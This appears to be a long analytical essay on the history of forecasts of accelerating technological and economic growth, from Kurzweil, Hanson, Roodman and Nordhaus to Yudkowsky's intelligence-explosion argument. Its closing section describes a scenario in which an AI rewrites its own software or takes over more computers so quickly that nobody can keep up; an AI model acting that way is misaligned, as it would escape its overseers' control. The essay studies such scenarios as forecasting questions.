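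*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) questioned 227 Zurich students from non-technical fields in the same month. An epidemic that grows by 26% a day goes from about 1,000 cases to a million in 30 days, but the students' median answer was 15,000. That is close to the total of about 13,000 cases after 30 days that *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) gives for a scenario in which precautions cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. Expressing the growth as a doubling time of three days reduced the share of biased answers from 90% to 67%.

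These experiments support Kurzweil's claim about untrained intuition. They are weaker evidence about people who forecast computing or AI for a living, because those forecasters already plot their data on logarithmic scales, where exponential growth is a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their estimates were close when the graph had a logarithmic scale.

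Mathematical education alone does not prevent exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the plan for a review of studies on the bias, notes that researchers have found it even in people with advanced training. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with more mathematical education did no better at first but learned more from instruction.

Logarithmic plots can also mislead forecasters. Extending the latest stretch as a straight line gives a forecast that is too low if growth is superexponential, as Kurzweil found for his 49 machines, because the points curve upwards. The forecast is too high if growth is near a ceiling. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had chosen the growth law in advance. Forecasters of AI disagree about which law applies, and they cannot settle that by pointing to each other's psychology.

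### What linear investors would do

Kurzweil also thought investors were undervaluing shares because they expected linear progress. His 2001 essay opens by promising readers $40 trillion if they understand it. He argued that an exponential outlook should triple the stock market's $20 trillion value, making the world's shareholders $40 trillion richer. He expected investors to adopt this outlook gradually over the next several years. The S&P 500 index of large American companies took about twenty years to triple.

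In the 2005 book, Kurzweil raised the offer to $80 trillion. But he also wrote that share prices in the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 had far exceeded any reasonable expectation, even of exponential growth. He blamed the opposite error, saying that people who first notice an exponential trend apply it too aggressively. That may be true, but a theory that allows both errors can explain any share price afterward.

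In an aside in *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) suggested that linear thinking might help explain the equity premium puzzle. Shares have historically earned much more than bonds, and economists have trouble explaining why investors did not buy enough shares to shrink the difference. Kling reasoned that if investors think linearly, growth will keep surprising them and shares will stay too cheap.

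Kling offered the higher return on shares than on bonds as support for Kurzweil, but it can also be used against him. Anyone who understood exponential growth could have profited for a century by buying shares, and their buying should have pushed prices up until the advantage disappeared. The premium persisted, but investors may demand it because shares are riskier. American output per head also grew at a fairly steady 2% a year for most of that time, so an investor who made the exponential forecast of the same percentage growth every year would have been about right.

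Kurzweil blurred this distinction. He called the American government's Social Security projections "entirely linear" because, by his account, they assumed economic growth of 3.5% a year for fifty years. That rate would multiply the economy by 5.6, while adding the first year's gain again each year would multiply it by only 2.75. The government's economists were compounding correctly but disagreed with Kurzweil about whether the growth rate would rise, and experiments on exponential growth bias are irrelevant to that question.

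Kling also derived testable figures from the law. If the rate of innovation doubles every decade, he reasoned, so should productivity growth. A rate of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025, raising average income from $35,000 to more than $250,000 in constant dollars. Kurzweil had similarly written in 2001 that the economy's underlying growth rate would double roughly every decade. American productivity grew by no more than about 2% a year in either of the two later decades.

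The economist Barkley Rosser had already explained at Econlib how this could happen. The number of patents had been rising for decades with little effect on productivity growth, as we would expect if research has diminishing returns. Another reader, Bernard Yomtov, observed that his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had owned five years earlier, but he was nowhere near that much more productive. The figures are therefore strong evidence against a general law of accelerating returns, but much weaker evidence against fast progress in computing, which can continue for a long time before it shows up in national output.

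### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil derived his dates for machine intelligence from the hardware curve. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second. The total, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and enough to match all human brains combined by about 2049.

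Kurzweil agreed with Moravec's critics that hardware would not be enough. He thought the best way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by 2030. But he also predicted that computers would learn to read with understanding in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Developers of language models took a route much closer to the second, and did not need a brain scan.

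In the 2005 book Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He had already bet on this in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered $10,000 against him. Their rules give each judge two hours with every candidate, which makes the test far harder than Turing's five-minute version.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. He calculated that by then $1,000 would buy about as much computing power as all human brains combined, so a trillion dollars spent on computers in one year would add a billion times that amount. He did not show why the threshold should be a billion. On his 2001 curve, a threshold of a million would make the date about seven years earlier.

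Kurzweil's singularity is less abrupt than Vinge's. Growth remains finite and has no mathematical break, though it would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their minds. He expected most people to keep up by merging with the machines. According to Long Now, he said that believers in the singularity considered him rather conservative because he expected a soft takeoff.

Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and that he told *The Guardian* people would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. That is twenty doublings, or about one a year from the book's publication. РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him recalling that he first named 2029 in 1999, and that experts at a Stanford conference held to discuss the prediction thought a hundred years more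 likely.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has become less clear, as he now speaks of AGI as well as the Turing test. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026, he admitted that the definition of AGI could be vague, but said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*).

Kurzweil has been less consistent about ageing. In 2016 he expected medicine to start adding a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year from about 2029, but at the conference he said 2032. He is also writing a book about the arrival of AGI and plans to publish it in 2029.

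## 2000 to 2021: the claim of acceleration is tested

Kurzweil based a law about all technology mostly on evidence from computers. World economic output is a broader test, and historians have roughly estimated it back to the Stone Age. These estimates contain the best quantitative evidence that change has accelerated. Researchers who instead counted inventions or scientists mostly concluded that progress was slowing or taking more effort.

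### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, thought the economy had grown at a steady rate for very long periods and then switched abruptly to a faster one. He made this argument for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings by 2008 |
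|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

The first doubling time comes from the human population. It grew from about 10,000 early humans to 4 million over 2 million years, which takes between eight and nine doublings.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits a sum of exponentials to world output. Each term grows at a constant rate, but the growth rate of the total rises as faster-growing terms, negligible at first, overtake slower ones. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. However, the four-term model also has more adjustable constants than a hyperbola. One of its terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to no obvious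 historical period and seems only to smooth the transition to industry. Hanson preferred a version with three terms and an extra constant for how gradually each transition happens.

Hanson wrote that if another transition multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range fits better with a doubling time of about six years, which his preferred model gives for industry once its slow transition is complete. His other estimates vary. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 his estimate was about two weeks, and a later abstract of the growth-modes paper gives it in days.

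To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson compared the number of doublings in each growth mode. Industry had already doubled output more often than hunting or farming had, so the transition looked overdue. If he instead assumed that industry would last for 16 doublings, as the growth in animal brain size had before humans appeared, the transition would come in about 2075.

This forecast rests on two transitions, and the evidence for the older one is very uncertain. Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Both were fitted to data that included a century of industrial growth, so the check does not show that anyone could have predicted the rise of industry from farming-era data.

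Hanson also had an economic reason for expecting the next mode to come from intelligent machines. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, whereas farming, mining and transport each account for a few per cent. Improving any one of those sectors therefore could not transform growth, but machines that did most mental work could. Firms could make them much faster than people can raise and train a child, and their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. He thought the most likely way to build them was to copy a human brain in software. This argument would hold even if the growth modes followed no regular pattern, provided such machines could be built.

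Hanson acknowledged that growth from 1950 to 2003 had been fairly steady, with little sign of recent acceleration. This counts against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which predicts continuous acceleration, but is consistent with Hanson's model, in which growth stays constant until the next transition.

### Roodman's hyperbola

Others fitted a single accelerating curve to the same history. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably chose the day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

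David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output, which has slowed much less than population. His technical paper is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is roughly the share of output that people reinvest, and δ allows for depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

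The random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars, and a shock in one century changes the starting point for the next. Roodman estimated the constants as the values that made the recorded history most probable. He then simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BC and another 10,000 from 2019. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

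The ancient data are poor. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For most dates before 1500 he assumed that income per head rose in proportion to population, so the early part of his series largely reflects population. He tested how much the choice of data mattered.

| Data | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
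| From 1 million BC, with ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, with ten-yearly figures after 1950 (his preference) | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 63% lower | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 2.7 times higher | 2043 |

The ancient figures therefore have very little effect on the date, but they strongly affect the probability that growth takes off at all. In the model that starts a million years ago, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off, while in the model that starts in 10,000 BC a take-off was almost certain. Roodman's test also moved all the old figures in the same direction, so it would not detect an error in their overall pattern.

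The recent data fit the model less well. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier figures, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and output since 1990 was low in the predicted range. The simple curve through his data implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. It also implies a rise in output of about 55% between 2019 and 2025. Output actually rose by about 20%, and the pandemic explains only a small part of the difference.

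Economists can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth that followed. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the change to richer families having fewer children, which broke this loop. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas become harder to find, constant growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it is no surprise that growth in the leading economies has not risen since 1880. A reader discussing *Modeling the Human Trajectory* online argued that models of early growth naturally fit for a while and then fail, and saw no great puzzle in this.

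Roodman did not expect infinite output either. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the research, he pointed out that real inventions take time to spread, and that these delays prevent infinities. When he added natural resources that economic activity depleted, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He took this as a sign that human history is unstable and could explode or collapse, and he considered AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

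### Modis and Huebner count inventions

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used, thought the same milestones showed that change was about to slow down. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined 13 lists of turning points since the Big Bang and preferred a logistic curve to an exponential. He later complained in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil had not defined his terms precisely, checked his data carefully or estimated the uncertainties.

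In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that interval. He applied this to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The interval after steam power was 103 years, the next two were 46 years each, and the Internet and AI were 28 years apart. He fitted the resulting complexity values with the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The curve peaks at about the present and puts the next milestone at around 2050. I calculate from his constants that the two after that would come in about 2085 and 2140.

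The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Modis reports that the curve explains 98% of the variation, but the first eight of the 13 values he fitted are close to zero, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few intervals. The lengths of those intervals depend on how he grouped events. He treats the Internet and genome sequencing as one milestone, and AI, big data and social media as another. Counting each development separately would shorten the intervals and move the peak.

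Milestone lists can also show acceleration where there was none, which is a problem for Kurzweil as much as for Modis. Each of Modis's first 11 milestones is between 1.8 and 4 times as far from 2000 as the one after it. People who write history in more detail as they approach their own time would produce this pattern even if change had been steady, and the apparent acceleration would always lead up to the date when they compiled the list.

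Modis did make forecasts that others could check. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* written twenty years later, he noted that the exponential trend had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His logistic curve had predicted the next one for about 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and his 2026 table dates it to 2023, later than the exponential dates but about ten years earlier than the logistic one.

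His forecasts about particular technologies did worse. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) expected Internet use to stop at 72% of Americans and to reach only 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union within a decade. More than 90% of Americans now use it, as do more than 60% of people elsewhere. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold from the roughly 3 billion in an Intel processor. The RTX 5090's chip has about 92 billion, roughly thirty times as many. Doubling every two years would have given about ninety times as many, so growth did slow, but much later than his curve required. He had earlier used data up to 1988 to predict, correctly, that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths.

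Modis thought that nothing could seriously affect society before reaching about a tenth of its final size, so any trend that already mattered could grow only about seven to 14 times more. Computer chips are a counterexample. Those of 1993 had about 3 million transistors and had already put computers in offices and homes, and the number of transistors per chip has since grown about 30,000-fold. His answer to Kurzweil's argument about successive paradigms was stronger. A series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, so replacing one method with another does not guarantee endless growth.

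Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the Pentagon's Naval Air Warfare Center, thought the peak had come much earlier. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) estimated that innovation had peaked in 1873 and that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit. He expected it to reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. According to Reason (2005), he used a list of 7,200 significant innovations since the Dark Ages and American patents per head. Patents per head peaked in 1915, halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

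Dividing by population matters greatly because world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000, so the rate per head could halve while the total number of innovations doubled. The rate per head reasonably measures how productive people are as inventors, but the total determines how fast technology changes. The patent trend has also reversed. Americans received about 1.7 times as many patents per head in 2019 as in 1999, putting the rate above the 1915 peak. Some of that increase reflects changes in what people can patent and why they do it, which is a good reason to distrust patents as evidence for either side.

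A later patent study by researchers associated with the Santa Fe Institute suggests that Huebner and his critics could both be partly right. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* reports that basic new technologies now appear much less often, but inventors keep finding new combinations of existing ones. Ogburn had argued in the 1920s that most inventions come about this way.

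### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would need software as well as hardware, and that writing the software would require a scientific understanding of how people think. They thought progress towards such an understanding would get harder, because each discovery about a natural system reveals further detail, and scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it. They called this the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

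Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. He answered that regular behaviour can emerge from many unpredictable events, as the pressure of a gas does from the random motion of its molecules. He also denied that software improved slowly, citing a production-planning problem on which performance had improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors had contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

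His main reply was that scientists would not need to understand each of the brain's circuits separately, because the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and the brain's initial design cannot contain more information than that. But a short description can still be very hard to understand. Biologists have had the full sequence of the human genome for years and still cannot work out from it how a brain develops.

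Both sides assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Engineers have since trained large language models without a theory of human thought, and researchers still struggle to explain how those models produce their answers. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that the mind is difficult to understand, but that difficulty has slowed engineers much less than the two men expected.

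### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured a similar brake in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", published in 2020. Their starting point was an equation:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the number also reflects equipment and other costs. Its best-known result concerns Moore's law. The density of transistors grew at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 doubling it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research productivity had fallen 41-fold since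 the 1930s while the number of researchers had risen 23-fold.

This doesn't contradict Kurzweil's chart of computing power, because output can grow exponentially as long as the number of researchers rises as fast as their productivity falls. Density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last. Companies could afford to hire them because each generation of chips opened new markets. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken longer than the last, and only about ten would have happened by 2014. Density would have risen roughly a thousandfold instead of about three millionfold.

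Roodman pointed out that falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration. Suppose output equals technology multiplied by everything else, such as workers and factories, and both start at 1. In each generation, everything else grows by the amount of output. Technology grows by output divided by its own current level, so each further unit of technology takes more output to produce.

| Generation | Technology | Everything else | Output | Growth in output |
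|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 6-fold |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 12.5-fold |

A unit of technology costs four times as much in the third generation as in the first, yet output grows faster each generation because the economy has much more to spend. This works only if the number of workers grows along with everything else, and it stopped doing so when families became smaller. Recent arguments about AI research center on whether AI systems could take the place of the missing researchers.

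Productivity across the whole economy may not have been growing exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage, and that the yearly amount increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If the yearly amount stays constant, productivity growth that starts at 2% falls to 1% after fifty years. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the additive and exponential models across countries and periods and again favoured the additive one. They also found that professional forecasts match it. If they are right, the intuitive linear view is the correct way to forecast productivity, although it fails badly for computer chips.

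### Nordhaus looks for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if a singularity were coming. He published his answer, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", as a working paper in 2015 and in final form in 2021.

In his model, the result depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the relative use of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, firms and households spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. Computing eventually dominates the economy, which then grows at the pace of computing. If the elasticity is below 1, that share falls, and the slower-improving parts of the economy hold back the rest.

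For example, suppose computing accounts for 5% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 2, it would reach half of all spending in about 28 years. With an elasticity of 1.25, this would take about 112 years, and with an elasticity of 0.5, its share would shrink.

Nordhaus derived several tests from the model. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be rising, owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Consumers should also be spending more of their money on the products whose prices were falling fastest.

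Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not rising, and consumers did not shift their spending towards the fastest-improving products. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that his extrapolation put a singularity about a century or more away. These results are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the future, because the elasticity could change. Computers that can do only a few of a worker's tasks are poor substitutes for the worker, but they would become very close substitutes if they could do nearly all of them.

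### How the forecasts fared

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. His claimed accuracy of 86% combines the first two groups. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

Stuart Armstrong organised the best-known independent assessments. He divided the predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers to grade them. They judged a little over 40% of the statements for 2009 to be true or weakly true. For 2019, they judged only about a quarter to be true or weakly true, and about half to be plainly false.

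Much of the gap comes from how strictly each grader read a prediction. Kurzweil often predicted what most people would be doing, and a lenient grader could count such a prediction as correct if the technology existed. For example, he predicted that people would create most text by speech recognition in 2009. The software existed, but most people were still typing. Kurzweil also had an obvious interest in the result, but Armstrong's volunteers were not a representative panel and often disagreed with one another.

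Kurzweil's errors were mostly in expecting technologies to spread sooner than they did, and his record was worse over twenty years than over ten. Some of his false predictions for 2019 have since become more accurate. For example, he expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities and using them as companions and teachers, which many people now do with chatbots. An error of a few years makes little difference to someone preparing for a technology, but the claim about machine intelligence is that most forecasters make the opposite error and expect advances too late.

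Armstrong had also studied a larger group of forecasters with Kaj Sotala. In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), they analysed a database that included 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, which suggested that experts knew nothing useful about the date.

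The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, including whether it rested on expert authority, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts classified the forecasters by occupation, it found that people working on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it.

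## 2008 to 2020: the argument that there will be no warning

By 2010 most of the predicted dates for machine intelligence had proved too early. That year Google revealed that it had built self-driving cars. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had expected driving to remain beyond computers, and the cars became the standard example of AI arriving ahead of expectations.

### The driverless car

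In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to work out which jobs computers would leave to people. They judged driving very hard to automate, because they could hardly imagine anyone writing rules for everything a driver takes in at once when turning left across oncoming traffic. A contest that year seemed to support them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered less than eight.

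In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on Californian roads with only occasional human control. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and again in *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT contrasted this with Levy and Murnane's judgment. They explained the surprise with Kurzweil's chessboard. They counted a doubling every 18 months from 1958, when US government statisticians first tracked investment in information technology, and reached the 32nd square in 2006. They wrote that progress on the hardest problems in computing had been gradual for a long time and then became sudden.

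Progress in self-driving cars seemed less sudden to anyone who had followed DARPA's contests. Five driverless vehicles finished a desert course in 2005, and six finished a course with traffic and junctions in 2007. Google then hired several of the people who had built them.

Commercial service took much longer. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in about half a dozen American metropolitan areas, and Chinese companies ran fleets of their own. People still did nearly all the world's driving.

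The main difficulty was rare events. Someone dies on American roads about once in every 80 million miles of driving, so a test of 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over is almost no evidence of whether a car is safe without one. Levy and Murnane were wrong about whether engineers could build such a car, but a truck driver who relied on their book in 2004 would have kept a job for the next twenty years.

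### Filling Lake Michigan

In 2013, Kevin Drum, a journalist at the magazine *Mother Jones*, used a lake instead of a chessboard to illustrate doubling. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), a post introducing his article, he wrote that he wanted to show how continuous growth can look insignificant for a long time and then explode. In his example, quoted in *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, Lake Michigan has been emptied in 1940 and you have to refill it. You start by adding one fluid ounce, and every 18 months you add twice as much as the time before.

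The lake holds about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces. After 57 doublings, the single ounce has grown to an addition of 1.4 × 10¹⁷, which together with the earlier additions exceeds the lake's volume. Fifty-seven doublings take 85 and a half years, so the lake fills in the middle of 2025. The table gives the total after the latest addition, with the depth averaged over the whole surface.

| Year | Share of the lake filled | Average depth |
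|---|---|---|
| 1970 | almost nothing (16,000 gallons) | too thin to measure |
| 2000 | 0.001% | 1 millimetre |
| Early 2010 | 0.08% | 7 centimetres |
| 2015 | 1.4% | 1.2 metres |
| 2021 | 22% | 18 metres |
| 2024 | 87% | 74 metres |
| Mid-2025 | full | 85 metres |

The depth can be checked against a newspaper's answer to a reader, reproduced in the blog post *Water* (2009), which equates 13 inches of water over the lake's 22,300 square miles with 5.044 trillion gallons. At that ratio, the 1.1 trillion gallons added by early 2010 would be just under three inches deep. The lake would have taken 70 years to reach that depth, and it would be full 15 years later.

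In the picture, an ounce of water stands for one calculation per second and a full lake for a human brain, as in the title of a radio piece about Drum's article, *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (Wood, 2013). The picture is based on computers managing about one calculation per second in 1940 and doubling in power every 18 months since. The lake's volume in ounces is close to Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power in calculations per second. On Moravec's estimate, which is more than a thousand times lower, the seven centimetres of water in 2010 would already have been enough for a brain.

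The result also depends on which computer is used. The RTX 5090, the $2,000 graphics card of 2025, is equivalent to about five centimetres of water. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer of that year, would fill the lake ten times over. Kotak, in *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, treats the lake as full now that 2025 has passed, and expects the doubling to continue. But Drum also assumed that hardware and software would progress together, and the water represents only the hardware.

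### How wide is the human range?

The water in Drum's analogy rises at a predictable rate, and people are surprised because they notice it so late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which came to specialise in the risks of advanced AI, gave another reason why people would notice late. They judge intelligence by comparing one person with another, so the distance from a dull person to a brilliant one seems enormous. On Yudkowsky's longer scale, which also included a mouse and a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein stand almost side by side, because all people have the same brain structures and brains of about the same size.

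If a machine moves along this scale at a steady speed, it spends a long time below the human range and then passes through it quickly. Observers who consider it stupid would be right until shortly before it surpassed everyone. Bostrom used the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Tim Urban brought it to a much larger audience in 2015 with "The AI Revolution", an illustrated essay on his blog *Wait But Why*.

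*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* supports the argument with the timing of evolution. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million, with minor changes in brain structure, to get from chimpanzees to people. If AI researchers took 15 years over the first stage and progress followed the same ratio, the second would take a year and a half. The step from an average person to Einstein would take even less time.

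Bostrom added a formula for the speed. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, and R is recalcitrance. While people do the work, O depends on their numbers and budgets. Once the system does most of the work itself, O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R is inversely proportional to I, growth is hyperbolic, and if R rises in proportion to I, the system improves at a constant rate. The formula helps organise the disagreement but cannot resolve it, because nobody has measured R.

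The width of the narrow range also depends on the units used to measure it. Five million years is a short time for evolution, but the same step may still be a long one for engineers. A chess program could beat an amateur like Dreyfus in 1967, but it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion, so the range of human players was very wide when measured in years of engineering. Other ranges have turned out narrower. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models did little better than guessing on reasoning-heavy science questions in early 2023, and they were outscoring experts with PhDs by the time the paper appeared about two years later.

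A machine can also be better at some skills than at others. In Moravec's flood each skill has its own height, so a machine can be far above people in arithmetic while it is below them in housework. It then crosses the human range in different skills in different decades, and there may be no single moment to warn people about.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The narrow-range argument works even if people do all the research. Good's argument depended on machines that improve machines, and it left open whether each gain would bring another as large. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about investment. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back if it uses its thinking to acquire a bigger, faster or better-designed brain.

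He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose each time the team pulled a control rod further out, then settled at a new, higher level. On 2 December they pulled the rod out another twelve inches and k reached 1.0006. Instead of settling, the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before they shut the reaction down.

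The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission fragments. Without them, k would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

This has an obvious bearing on warning. Someone who watched only the graph of neutron levels would have seen it level off every time and expected it to do so again. Fermi knew that it wouldn't, because he understood how neutrons behave and had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands minds well enough to make a similar calculation. He described three possibilities:

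| Returns | What the AI's work achieves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, "fizzle" | Each further gain takes exponentially more work | Smarter machines are barely worth building, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1, "combustion" | Each AI adds a little to the research of the whole world economy | Growth speeds up over months or years |
| Prompt k well above 1, "explosion" | The AI rewrites its own software or takes over more computers | It gains so quickly that nobody else can keep up |

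In the fizzle, the gain from an amount of work w is only the natural logarithm of w. If w is 1,000 units, the gain is about 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work and starting again raises the gain only to about 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. In the explosion, "prompt" means that the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought an explosion was the most plausible of the three. His main evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains had not fallen sharply. He also argued that human history is a poor guide to self-improving machines, because people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing but could never use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons.

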